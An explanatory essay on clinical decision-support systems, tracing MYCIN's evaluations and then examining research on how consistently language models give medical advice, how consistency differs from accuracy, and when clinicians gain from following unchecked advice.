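# Consistent advice, trust and reliance in clinical decision-support systems

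## Computer systems that advise clinicians

A clinical decision-support system is software that gives a clinician advice, a warning or a risk estimate about a particular patient. Examples include a program that warns a doctor when two prescribed drugs are dangerous together, a score in a hospital record that estimates an inpatient's chance of developing sepsis, and a chatbot to which a doctor types a short history and a question. The software applies medical knowledge, which experts wrote down or a computer extracted from texts and old records, to facts about the patient and produces a suggestion. A doctor, nurse or pharmacist then decides whether to act on it.

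That last step is difficult because clinicians most want advice where their own knowledge runs out, which is also where they are least able to check it. Since the 1970s, researchers have argued about what makes such advice useful, how clinicians come to trust the system that gives it, and how closely they should follow it. MYCIN, a program built at Stanford University in the 1970s to advise on serious infections, is a good place to begin, partly because its builders kept detailed records of how it performed and why it never came into wide use.

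### A consultation with MYCIN

MYCIN was an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice on a case. Its medical knowledge consisted of several hundred if-then rules supplied by infectious-disease physicians on the project. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* divides the program into a part that collects facts from the physician and works out a treatment, a part that explains the reasoning, and a part that lets experts add or change rules.

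The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* reproduces a 1978 session about a real Stanford patient, a 34-year-old man with signs of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. His doctors did not use the program to treat him. The user typed answers to 43 numbered questions at a terminal, and some of the answers were "unknown", which the program accepts. The man had had neurological symptoms for a day and was already receiving one antibiotic, cephalothin. His spinal fluid had very little glucose and a white-cell count of 100, with 99 per cent of those cells of the type that gathers in bacterial infection. The laboratory had seen no organism in the fluid under the microscope, and the culture had not yet come back. The infection was therefore almost certainly bacterial, and it had to be treated before anyone could say which bacterium was responsible.

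Question 35 was whether the man had caught the infection in hospital. Instead of answering, the user typed WHY, and the screen showed Rule 545. In ordinary English, the rule is that if the infection is meningitis, the stain showed no organisms, the infection is bacterial, the patient has not had neurosurgery, he is more than ten days old, and he caught the infection in hospital, there is evidence for several organisms, among them *E. coli* (0.75), *Klebsiella* (0.5) and a staphylococcus (0.3). The facts already entered satisfied every condition but the last. The user then typed HOW to see why the system had concluded that the infection was bacterial, got a list of seven more rules, and answered yes to Question 35. A few questions later, the user confirmed that the man had serious burns, which under Rule 578 counted as evidence for *Pseudomonas*, another hospital bacterium.

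The program's final list of organisms that treatment should cover was *E. coli*, *Pseudomonas*, *Klebsiella* and the pneumococcus. After receiving three more facts (no drug allergies, healthy kidneys and a weight of 70 kilograms), it recommended ampicillin, 3.5 grams every four hours, with gentamicin, 119 milligrams every eight hours. The printout included the calculation of the doses from body weight and a warning against mixing the two drugs in one bottle. When the user ruled out ampicillin, the program offered gentamicin with penicillin and rated the two regimens equivalent.

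A doctor can inspect every step of this and see that Rule 545 applied, but still have no idea whether 0.75 is the right figure for *E. coli*. The figures are certainty factors, which express the rule-writer's own judgement of how strongly the conditions point to each organism, not frequencies counted in patients. Their exact values turned out to have little effect on MYCIN's decisions, less than the content of the rules did. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter that members of the project wrote afterwards, reports that the decisions barely changed when two colleagues varied the factors over a wide range.

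### How specialists judged the advice

The team tried three times to evaluate MYCIN's advice. In the first study, five Stanford specialists reviewed its handling of 15 cases of bacteraemia, or bacteria in the blood. In the second, ten specialists, half of them from other centres, carried out a similar review. The approval rate was about 75 per cent both times, which disappointed the team because they had wanted 90 per cent before letting anyone use the program on a ward. But the reviewers knew that they were assessing a computer, and some seem to have marked it harshly for that reason (one complained that the program had no adequate sense of how sick the patient was). The team also didn't know what a human specialist would have scored.

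In the third study, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), a physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital. MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment each patient had actually received was added as a tenth prescription. Eight specialists from other institutions, who had all published on meningitis, then rated the hundred prescriptions. They did not know who had written each one, or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

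The evaluators found MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 65 per cent of the time. The five faculty members averaged 55.5 per cent, with a high of 62.5, and the student scored 30. MYCIN's prescriptions covered every treatable organism, while the student's failed to do so in three of the ten cases. The county hospital's doctors also covered every treatable organism, but they did so by prescribing two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight a single drug or none would have been enough.

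MYCIN did well, but its lead over the best-rated faculty member was only two ratings out of eighty. The blinding mattered because Yu had written some of MYCIN's rules, including Rule 545. The study supports the claim that MYCIN chose drugs for meningitis about as well as Stanford's specialists did, but it gives little reason to think that MYCIN chose better.

More surprisingly, *The Problem of Evaluation* reports that any two of the eight judges agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59 per cent of the time. They reached no two-thirds majority either way on 53 of the hundred prescriptions. In 22 instances a judge gave different marks to identical treatments for the same patient, perhaps because the doses differed. A further analysis treated the judges' own recommendations as prescriptions for the other judges to mark. Their average approval was 70 per cent, a little above MYCIN's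 65 per cent, and half of the judges outscored all ten prescribers. MYCIN's score was thus close to what the specialists could get from one another, and the team came to think that an approval rate of 90 per cent had never been realistic.

The team counted MYCIN as correct if it agreed with the experts, even where the experts proved mistaken. The laboratory did eventually identify the organism in each case, but a sensible prescription covers the likely organisms, and it seems odd to call it wrong because of a very rare bacterium that no expert would have predicted. Patient outcomes are also an unreliable standard, since some patients die despite the best treatment and others recover despite bad treatment.

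### Why it never entered routine use

No ward ever used MYCIN routinely. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, from the same book, gives reasons that have little to do with the quality of the advice. A physician would have had to find a free terminal, log on, and retype laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. When the shared research machine was busy, a session could take half an hour or even an hour. Most doctors were content with how they already chose antibiotics. Two of the project's physicians were leaving Stanford, money for extending the rules was hard to find, and the programmers had become more interested in the design's flaws than in installing the system. Edward Shortliffe, who had run the first evaluation for his dissertation, made the same point in a 1982 editorial titled "Good Advice is Not Enough".

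MYCIN's builders expected doctors to reject it, but never ran the trial that would have tested this. Active work on the system stopped in late 1978, and within five years a new generation of antibiotics had made its rules badly out of date. The team's next system, ONCOCIN, advised on chemotherapy in Stanford's cancer clinic from May 1981. It replaced a form that doctors already had to fill in, took five to seven minutes to use, and let the doctor accept or change the proposed treatment.

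### Four kinds of system

MYCIN and ONCOCIN are rule-based expert systems that advise physicians, who decide on the treatment. Given the same facts, the same version of such a program applies the same rules and gives the same advice. However, two users may describe the same patient differently. Changing one rule can also make the program mishandle cases it used to handle well, so *The Problem of Evaluation* recommends rerunning a library of old cases after each change.

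Drug and reminder alerts are much simpler, and often consist of a single rule in the electronic record. For example, a warning appears when a doctor orders penicillin for a patient whose record lists a penicillin allergy, and a reminder appears when a vaccination is due. The same order and the same record always produce the same alert. Clinicians can usually dismiss an alert, though some hospitals make a few impossible to bypass.

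A statistical risk score estimates how likely a patient is to have or develop a condition, using a formula that a computer has fitted to past patients' records. The same inputs give the same score until someone refits the formula, but a patient's score will change as new test results are added to the record. Hospitals often set a threshold above which the score triggers an alert. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 studies, describes a sepsis system of this sort, whose evaluators counted how often an alert led to action. The clinician still decides what to do for the patient, but triage software that moves urgent scans to the front of the queue has already influenced which patient gets attention first.

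Language models are programs trained on very large amounts of text that answer typed questions in ordinary prose. Unlike the other systems in this section, they can give different answers to the same question. A model builds its answer piece by piece and usually picks each piece partly by chance, so the wording can change and sometimes the advice does too. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians’ interactions with AI* lists general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and medical tools that draw on the biomedical literature, such as OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. As with the other systems, the clinician makes the decision. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* quotes trainee general practitioners in Germany, who typically worked out their own diagnosis first and then used the model as a second opinion. One of them said, "I let myself be inspired, but I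 don't let myself be persuaded."

### Measures of accuracy

When a case has a right answer, researchers can score a system against it. Suppose a blood test is meant to detect a liver disease, and a biopsy settles who has it. Accuracy is the share of all patients for whom the test gives the correct result. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease who test positive. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease who test negative. The base rate is the share of all tested patients who have the disease. Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, and it falls as the disease gets rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

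Accuracy is the most popular of these measures but can be the least informative. If two patients in a hundred have the disease, a test that is always negative is 98 per cent accurate but detects no cases. Yet of 73 diagnostic studies with measurable outcomes in the review by Strong and colleagues, 39 used accuracy as their main measure and 12 used sensitivity.

### What clinicians use now

Drug and reminder alerts run within the electronic record, and more than 99 per cent of non-federal acute-care hospitals in the US had a certified record by 2024, according to Healthcare Innovation's *ONC*. That figure does not show which alerts hospitals have switched on. ASTP (2025), the US government's office for health information technology, found that 71 per cent of hospitals used predictive models, which produce risk scores, within their records in 2024. Most had evaluated models for accuracy and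 bias, but fewer had evaluated all or most of their models. Generative AI, which includes language models, is less common within the record. *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine* cites a national survey in which 31.5 per cent of US hospitals had it there and another 24.7 per cent planned to add it within a year.

Individual doctors have adopted AI faster. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, which covered 1,692 US physicians in January and February, 72 per cent of those who answered the question used at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48 per cent in 2024. (The association's headline figure of 81 per cent includes the 9 per cent who were unsure what their practice offered.) Much of this use is for paperwork, such as drafting notes and discharge instructions. The share using AI to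 summarise research and standards of care, which is closer to advice, rose from 13 to 39 per cent in two years, while only 17 per cent used it to assist with diagnosis. NIA Samara's *Уже почти 60% российских врачей применяют ИИ* reports a survey from September and October 2026 in which 59 per cent of 1,000 doctors in Russia and Belarus used AI at work and 30 per cent checked drug combinations with it. Half of the doctors used no tool provided by their employer.

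The largest body of data comes from OpenEvidence. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes a study, published in *JAMA* in October 2026, that followed some 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners on the platform. The platform had 355 active users in January 2024 and 703,265 in June 2026. About 52 per cent of queries concerned clinical decisions, more often about treatment than about diagnosis. These are counts of questions on one company's product, and do not measure how often clinicians followed the answers. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* notes that three of the study's authors work for the company. About 70 per cent of the surgeons' questions were on subjects other than surgery, where they may have been less able to check the answers.

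## What consistent advice is, and how it differs from correct advice

A doctor who cannot check a piece of advice can still ask for it again. If the second answer matches the first, the doctor will probably feel more confident in it. The match justifies that added confidence only if a wrong answer would have been less likely than a correct one to be repeated.

A system's advice is consistent if it stays the same for cases that do not differ in any clinically relevant way. Consistency depends only on how pieces of advice compare with one another, not on whether they are right for the patient. Researchers can therefore measure it without knowing the right answer, which makes it easy to test but also easy to over-interpret.

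### Four kinds of consistency

Repeatability means that a system answers consistently when asked the same question again. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* (Shyr, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition from draft guidance by the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical software. The guidance defines repeatability as the agreement of repeated measurements under the same conditions. MYCIN meets this standard trivially. A language model may not, because chance can affect its choice of words. A setting called temperature controls how much. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely next piece of text, so it should repeat itself exactly. At higher temperatures, it picks less likely pieces more often.

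Advice is consistent on rewording if it stays the same when the same facts are described in different words, as when one doctor types a line of abbreviations and another writes full sentences. The advice should also stay the same if a doctor objects, for example by asking "Are you sure?", but adds no new fact. If the doctor adds that the patient is allergic to penicillin, the case has changed, and a system that repeated its recommendation of ampicillin would be dangerous.

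Consistency across clinically alike patients is harder to test because someone has to decide which patients are alike. A patient's surname is irrelevant to the choice of antibiotic, while body weight affects the dose of gentamicin but not whether the infection is bacterial. Other differences are debatable. Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, asked six systems whether a woman who had to stop her blood thinner before a procedure should receive a short-acting substitute, known as bridging. All six cited or alluded to guidelines that generally advise against it. Only Grok 3 noted that her risk of stroke was higher than that of the patients in the BRIDGE trial, which had studied the practice. Whether she should get the usual advice depends on whether that difference matters.

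Finally, advice can change between versions of the software. MYCIN's builders could rerun their library of old cases after changing a rule, but a doctor using a chatbot may not know that anything has changed. Jo, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, note that the web version of GPT-5.2 sends each question to one of two variants of the model, and that the user can't see or control which one. They argue that a hospital would have to lock the version it uses and retest it periodically. Still, perfect consistency across versions isn't desirable, because correcting mistakes means changing some advice. An update may also introduce new mistakes, which makes the system's errors harder to foresee.

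### How researchers measure repeatability

Suppose a researcher asks a yes-or-no question ten times and gets eight yeses and two noes. The simplest measure of repeatability is the share of runs that gave the most common answer, here 80 per cent. For a yes-or-no question, this share is always at least 50 per cent, and with five runs it is at least 60 per cent, because the most even split is three to two.

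Another measure is the share of pairs of runs that agree. In this example, the ten runs make 45 pairs, and 29 of them (64 per cent) agree.

Entropy measures how mixed the answers are. If *p* is the share of yeses, the entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). It is 0 when all the answers are the same and 1 when they split evenly. The three measures can give quite different impressions of the same ten answers:

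| Split of ten answers | Share giving the most common answer | Share of pairs that agree | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 9 to 1 | 90% | 80% | 0.47 |
| 8 to 2 | 80% | 64% | 0.72 |
| 5 to 5 | 50% | 44% | 1 |

None of these measures corrects for chance agreement. A program that ignored the patient and said yes at random 90 per cent of the time would agree with itself on 82 per cent of pairs (0.9² + 0.1²). Fleiss' kappa corrects for this with the formula (*P* − *C*) / (1 − *C*), where *P* is the observed share of agreeing pairs and *C* is the share expected by chance, given how often each answer occurs across all the cases. The random program would score about 0, and a program that never changed its answer for a given patient would score 1, provided it did not give every patient the same answer.

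Free-text answers need a different measure because two answers can mean the same thing in different words. Shyr and colleagues used a program that turns each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. They also calculated the entropy of the probabilities from which the model picked each piece of text. This second measure can detect cases where two answers both name meningitis but another diagnosis was almost as probable in one of them.

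### Two systems with the same accuracy

Imagine two systems that answer yes-or-no questions, each with one right answer. The variable system has an 80 per cent chance of being right each time it answers. The fixed system is always right on the same 80 per cent of questions and always wrong on the rest. Both are 80 per cent accurate, and researchers could not tell them apart by asking each question only once.

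If each question is asked twice, the variable system is right both times in 64 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.8) and wrong both times in 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2). Its two answers therefore agree 68 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for the fixed system.

If a yes-or-no system is 80 per cent accurate on average and its runs are independent, two runs on the same case will agree at least 68 per cent of the time. Agreement is 68 per cent if the system is equally accurate on every case, and higher if its accuracy varies between cases. For a system that is 99 per cent accurate, the minimum is 98 per cent. A very accurate system is therefore also highly consistent, but a system can be perfectly consistent at any level of accuracy, including zero. If two runs disagree on a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, but both may be wrong even if they agree.

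With the fixed system, the same 20 patients in every hundred get wrong advice however often the doctor asks. With the variable system, every patient has a one-in-five risk of wrong advice, and the doctor can reduce it by asking five times and taking the majority answer, which would be right 94 per cent of the time. But if the cases the fixed system gets wrong have something in common, doctors may learn to recognise them.

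### Asking the same question again

Between 24 March and 8 April 2025, Landon and colleagues put four short inpatient cases to GPT-4o, GPT-o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenEvidence. They asked each question five times, in fresh sessions on the ordinary web interfaces. They chose decisions on which guidelines give limited direction and doctors are known to differ. Besides bridging, the decisions were whether to transfuse a man with heart failure whose haemoglobin had fallen to 6.9, just under the usual threshold of 7; whether to restart a blood thinner two days after a bleeding ulcer; and whether to send home a man recovering from pneumonia whose kidney test had worsened slightly.

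The systems split four to two in favour of transfusion, three to three on the blood thinner, three to three on discharge, and five to one against bridging. Individual systems also changed their recommendations when a case was repeated. Of the 24 combinations of system and case, 12 produced the same recommendation all five times, six split four to one, and six split three to two, which is the 0.60 that the study reports as its lowest consistency. The systems were far more consistent than a coin toss, which would split three to two in about 62 per cent of such tests, but a doctor who asked twice would still have got conflicting advice about a quarter of the time. Only OpenEvidence never changed its recommendation.

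Jo and colleagues used 107 consecutive real cases of liver, bile-duct and pancreas cancer that a team of specialists discussed at a South Korean hospital between September 2024 and August 2025. From November 2025 to May 2026, the researchers gave each case summary four times to GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model had to choose between surgery, chemotherapy, radiation, surveillance and further tests. The later answers differed from the first in 12.8 per cent of repeats for Gemini, 22.7 per cent for GPT-5.2, 28.0 per cent for Claude and 30.2 per cent for GPT-4o.

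Gemini was the most consistent on every measure, but the ranking of the other models depended on the measure. Claude departed from its first answer more often than GPT-5.2 did, yet had a higher Fleiss' kappa (0.572 against 0.535). Their raw pairwise agreement was almost identical (74.0 and 74.5 per cent), but Claude spread its answers more evenly over the options, so less of its agreement could be attributed to chance.

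Which answer was counted also affected how closely the models seemed to match the specialists. Claude's first answers matched the team's decision in 48.6 per cent of cases, the lowest of the four models, but its most frequent answers matched it in 66.3 per cent. Compared with the average single run, however, taking the most frequent answer raised agreement by only two to seven percentage points across the four models, and part of that rise came from excluding cases with tied answers. Most disagreements with the team therefore remained when the models were asked repeatedly, as they would with the fixed system.

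Few earlier studies could have detected any of this. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies that compared language models with cancer specialists' decisions or guidelines, and found that only nine had repeated identical questions and only three had fully reported settings such as temperature. Results of the repeated tests varied widely. In one study of 362 breast-cancer patients, 32 per cent of ChatGPT's responses were fully consistent, while in a study of head and neck cancer Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent every time.

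### Why the results differ

The sharpest contrast comes from *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026). The study used 50 dilemmas written for it, each with two medically reasonable options that favour different values, such as whether to detain a psychiatric patient against his will or respect his wish to leave. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, answered each dilemma ten times at a temperature of 1.0, which allows considerable random variation. Twenty-five US physicians answered once each.

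The physicians were badly divided. Neither option got more than 70 per cent of their votes in 24 of the 50 cases, and the median entropy of their answers was 0.855, equivalent to a split of 18 to 7. The median entropy was zero for 11 of the 12 models. The models mostly repeated the same answer, on questions where one might expect the most variation.

Newer models may be more consistent than those of early 2025, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because Jo and colleagues found plenty of variation in GPT-5.2 and some in Gemini 3 Pro. The choice of measure explains a little more. A median entropy of zero means that all ten answers matched in at least half of the cases, but it doesn't measure how much the answers varied in the others. Two of the six systems in the inpatient study, GPT-o1 and OpenEvidence, would also have scored zero by this measure.

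Differences between the cases probably explain much of the rest. Chandak and colleagues stated the patient's or family's wishes, ruled out any obvious third option and made it hard to put off the decision. The inpatient questions were a few lines long and left more open. When asked whether to restart the blood thinner before discharge, the systems that advised waiting suggested delays of 4 to 14 days, so a small shift in timing could change the answer from no to yes. The cancer study offered five options and classified each plan by its first treatment, so chemotherapy followed by surgery counted as a different answer from surgery alone. Settling the matter would require putting the same cases to the same models under both sets of conditions, which no one has yet done.

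In these experiments, the researchers never challenged the model's answers. They asked their question, recorded the answer and started a new session. A model that gives the same recommendation in ten fresh sessions might still abandon it when a senior doctor objects, and the experiments did not measure how often that happens.

### Rewording the question

A model may change its decisions when the same text is run again, so a fair test of rewording has to allow for those changes. Chandak and colleagues did this with three of their models. Rerunning the original text changed 3 per cent of decisions. Rewording the sentences that carried the ethical conflict, lightly or completely, changed fewer than 9 per cent. Reversing the meaning of those sentences, for instance by changing what the patient wanted, changed 23 per cent. Good advice should stay the same when only the wording changes, but a system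 can easily achieve this by ignoring the case, so a test also has to check that the advice responds to changes in the facts.

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested three paraphrases of each of 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, kept its original answer 90 per cent of the time, compared with only 49 per cent for OpenBioLLM, a small biomedical model. OpenBioLLM was also the least consistent of the six models when the question was unchanged, so rewording cannot explain all of its changed answers.

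Accuracy scores can miss changes in a system's answers when questions are reworded. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, tested four models, including three that can process images, on multiple-choice questions about pathology slides. Paraphrasing the questions changed between 8 and 23 per cent of the answers but had no detectable effect on accuracy. For example, a system might correctly answer 60 of 100 questions, each about a different patient. If rewording turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, the system still scores 60, even though its advice has changed for 20 patients.

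### Consistent and wrong

The specialists in the cancer study chose chemotherapy for 77 of their 107 patients. A program that printed "chemotherapy" for every case would have matched them 72 per cent of the time, about as often as Gemini 3 Pro did on average and more often than the other three models. It would also have been perfectly consistent, but useless, because it would have given the wrong advice for every patient who needed an operation.

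A sophisticated system can also give consistent answers that depend little on the patient. SlideChat, an assistant built to answer questions about pathology slides, was the least affected by rewording of the systems that Zhang and colleagues tested. It answered 74.8 per cent of one set of questions correctly with the slide and 74.4 per cent without it. Giving it another patient's slide made no detectable difference either. SlideChat's base model scored only 43.5 per cent without the slide, so SlideChat had apparently learned from its training which answers tend to go with which questions. Its answers could easily be consistent even between patients with different tumours.

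*Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026) provides the clearest example of stable error. Hariprasad tested five models small enough to run offline on an ordinary computer, as a rural clinic might want. Each model answered 600 questions from three medical question sets, with each question worded five ways. The temperature was set to zero, so any change in a model's answers came from the wording. Google's Gemma 2 was the most consistent model on all three sets, but it was also the least accurate of the four models trained to follow instructions. Only Meditron-7B, which had no such training, did worse. On 77 of the 200 questions in the US licensing-exam set, Gemma 2 chose the same wrong option for all five wordings.

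On that set, Gemma 2 gave the same answer to all five wordings for 127 questions. It was right on about 50 of these, or 39 per cent, compared with 40 per cent over the whole set. A doctor who rephrased the question four times and got the same answer each time would have had no more reason to believe it than before. These models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than the ones most clinicians now use, so the figures do not apply to current models, but rephrasing a question may still fail to expose an error.

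Larger models can be consistently wrong too. In the inpatient study, Gemini 2.0 Flash advised all five times against discharging the man with pneumonia. Keeping him another day was defensible, but Gemini consistently misapplied the definition of acute kidney injury in reaching that advice.

Consistency and accuracy are still related. Among the six models that Bolla and colleagues tested, the more consistent ones were generally also more accurate. OpenBioLLM was lowest on both measures, with 73 per cent consistency and 55 per cent accuracy, and MedGemma was highest, with 96 and 87 per cent. We would expect this from the arithmetic above, because a model that is usually right has little room to vary. Shyr and colleagues looked for a link within a single model, ChatGPT-4, which answered 518 exam questions a hundred times under each of five sets of instructions. Under four of the five, its answers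 were no more repeatable on questions it had got right than on those it had got wrong. However, the marks were for answers to the same questions in an earlier study, so some of the new answers might have deserved a different mark.

A stable answer also doesn't imply stable reasons. Bolla and colleagues asked each model to list the clinical findings behind its answer, removed those findings from the question one at a time, and asked again. They counted a finding as a real influence if removing it changed the answer. In one case GPT-4o-mini diagnosed a genetic syndrome in a newborn and listed the baby's facial features and heart defect among its reasons. The answer changed when the heart defect was removed, but not when the facial features were. Only 23.3 per cent of the listed findings passed this test, and the more consistent a model's answers to a question were, the fewer passed (a correlation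 of −0.466).

The paper takes this as a sign that consistent answers may come from shortcuts, with the reasons added afterwards. That may be so, but the measure itself would produce some of the correlation. A model whose answer changes at random will sometimes change it just after a finding has been removed, and the score, which does not correct for chance, will count that finding as having influenced the answer. An easy question may also contain several clues that are each sufficient, so removing any one of them does not change the answer. The result is a good reason not to treat a consistent answer as proof of sound reasoning, but it does not show that consistency makes the reasoning worse.

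### When experts disagree

When several options are defensible, advice can be inconsistent without any of it being wrong, so the objection to inconsistency raised so far does not apply. A competent doctor could transfuse the man with heart failure or wait a day, so a system that recommends transfusion in one session and waiting in the next has given appropriate advice both times.

Inconsistent advice is still a problem. Two identical patients would get different treatment, and nobody could explain why to either of them. A doctor who asked once would not know that the system might have given the opposite answer, and a doctor who already preferred to wait could keep asking until the system recommended it.

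Chandak and colleagues also see a danger in a system that always gives the same recommendation, even though it would avoid all this. Patients who disagree with one doctor's priorities can look for another doctor, whereas a single model used across a health system would apply the same priorities to everyone. The researchers estimated those priorities from the choices made in the 50 dilemmas. Respect for the patient's wishes received 43.7 per cent of the weight in the physicians' combined choices, but 6 to 13 per cent in those of GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The other eight models fell within the range of the individual physicians.

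The exact weights are somewhat uncertain because they depend on labels recording which values each option favours. When other physicians relabelled the cases, only six of the twelve models kept the same top priority. The panel was also a small group of volunteers, mostly from academic hospitals. But the worry remains even if the weights are inexact, because any model that answers close questions the same way every time will favour some values over others for every patient whose doctor follows it.

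One proposal is that a model's answers should vary as doctors' opinions do. If 55 per cent of physicians would detain the psychiatric patient, the model would recommend detention in 55 runs out of a hundred. This would reproduce the variety of medical opinion across a population, but it would do little to help the individual doctor, who sees one run and cannot tell whether physicians are split 55–45 or agree. The advice given about a particular patient would also depend on chance again.

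It seems better for the system to set out both options, explain what favours each, and state roughly how doctors are split between them. This account should stay the same every time, so consistency need not conflict with openness about disagreement. If the system also recommends an option, it should recommend the same one whenever the facts and the patient's priorities are the same, and be able to change its recommendation when those priorities change. Chandak and colleagues leave open whether models can reliably make that change, and cite evidence that models' own priorities are hard to shift.

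Current models do only part of this. In the 50 dilemmas, their written answers usually mentioned values on both sides but gave more space to the side they favoured. When the researchers removed the instruction to choose, about 99 per cent of the answers still recommended one option. In the inpatient study, no system pointed out that the question was uncertain, and OpenEvidence, the most consistent system, also gave the most concrete answers. In the bleeding ulcer case, it recommended restarting the blood thinner all five times and was the only system that did not mention the patient's risk of stroke. A busy doctor may well prefer a short, firm answer, but on these questions a firm answer makes medical opinion look more settled than it is.

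Doctors ask for advice because they have to act, so a balanced summary may not help them decide, particularly if the system presents every question as open. In 26 of the 50 dilemmas, more than 70 per cent of the physicians favoured one option, and a doctor would want to know that. The system therefore needs data on which questions doctors disagree about and by how much.

A decision-support system cannot tell how much doctors disagree from the variation in its own answers. Disagreement between runs may be a useful warning sign for other purposes, but in the 50 dilemmas the models' answers varied no more on the cases that divided the physicians than on the others (the average correlation was −0.005). Comparing several models might show more of the range of opinion, but the answers of a handful of models may not match the views of the profession. The information would have to come from doctors.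 Some hospitals already collect it. In the South Korean study, the specialists recorded how far they had agreed on each patient, with high confidence in 88 cases, moderate in 12 and low in seven. None of these studies tested whether doctors make better decisions when they see such figures beside the advice.

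## The argument that a system is worth having only if its advice is reliably appropriate

MYCIN's builders regarded accurate, reliable advice as essential to an expert system. According to *The Problem of Evaluation*, doctors will not accept a system unless they are convinced that its advice is reliable. That is a prediction about what doctors will accept. A stronger claim concerns what they ought to want: a system that advises clinicians is worth having only if its advice is reliably appropriate, meaning appropriate in nearly all the cases for which they use it. A persuasive demonstration can win acceptance for a bad system, and a slow computer can sink a good one, so the stronger claim needs an argument of its own. It runs roughly as follows:

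1. Advice helps a patient only if it changes what the clinician does.
2. The clinician often cannot check the advice with less effort than it would take to decide without it.
3. The clinician must therefore accept or reject unchecked advice on the strength of the system's record.
4. A record justifies acceptance only if the advice has been appropriate in case after case.
5. So a system without such a record either adds work, because the clinician has to decide the case anyway, or does harm, because the clinician follows advice that is too often wrong.

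MYCIN recommended ampicillin and gentamicin for a man with suspected meningitis. A doctor who had already chosen those drugs would have gained nothing. A doctor who had chosen something else could either have worked out which organisms were likely and which drugs covered them, which was the job MYCIN was meant to do, or trusted the program. Whether trusting it would have been sensible depends on how often its advice was right and how much harm its mistakes did.

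### When it pays to follow unchecked advice

Suppose a doctor has settled on a plan, the system recommends a different one, and there is no time to find out which is better. If the advice is correct, following it benefits the patient by some amount *G* compared with the original plan. If the advice is wrong, following it costs the patient *L*. If *p* is the chance that the advice is correct, the expected benefit of following it is *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*. This is positive only when

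*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

If *L* is nine times *G*, the advice must be correct more than 90 per cent of the time, because at exactly 90 per cent the gain from nine correct recommendations only offsets the loss from one wrong one.

| Loss from wrong advice, compared with gain from correct advice | Advice must be correct more than |
|---|---|
| One-ninth as large | 10% of the time |
| Equal | 50% |
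| Four times as large | 80% |
| Nine times as large | 90% |
| 99 times as large | 99% |

The chance *p* covers only the cases in which the doctor and the system differ, because following the advice changes nothing when they agree. It is therefore different from the accuracy that researchers usually report.

In a hypothetical group of 2,000 patients who may have a bacterial infection, a doctor makes the right decision about antibiotics for 85 per cent and a decision-support system for 90 per cent. Each is equally accurate on infected and uninfected patients, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 440 patients, and the system will be right about 270 of these, or 61 per cent. A system that is 90 per cent accurate is therefore right much less often in the cases where its advice could make a difference. If the doctor were 95 per cent accurate, the system would be right in only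 32 per cent of disagreements.

Whether 61 per cent is good enough depends on what the system recommends. Suppose leaving an infection untreated does nine times as much harm as giving antibiotics needlessly. In half of the disagreements, the system recommends antibiotics that the doctor would have withheld. This advice needs to be right only 10 per cent of the time, because correct advice prevents the greater harm and wrong advice causes the lesser one. In the other half, the system recommends withholding antibiotics that the doctor would have given, and this advice needs to be right 90 per cent of the time. The doctor should therefore follow the advice to treat and ignore the advice to withhold treatment. If a needless course of antibiotics counts as one unit of harm, doing so prevents 1,130 units, while following all the advice prevents only 500. The system would have to be about 98 per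 cent accurate overall before its advice to withhold treatment was worth following unchecked.

In practice, the doctor usually supplies the facts, so the doctor and the system may go wrong on the same patients, which leaves the system fewer chances to help. In tests of one diagnostic program, clinicians who were already considering the correct diagnosis were more likely to see it placed prominently on the program's list. When there are more than two options, the doctor and the system can also disagree and both be wrong. Or both choices can be defensible, as with the man with heart failure whom one doctor might transfuse and another might watch for a day. In these cases, following the advice makes little difference.

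The calculation changes if the doctor checks the advice. Suppose a check always detects wrong advice, and let *K* be the burden of checking, counting the doctor's time and any risk from further tests. The doctor then keeps the original plan whenever the advice is wrong, so the expected benefit is *pG* − *K*. If *K* is a fifth of *G*, even advice that is correct only a quarter of the time is worth checking.

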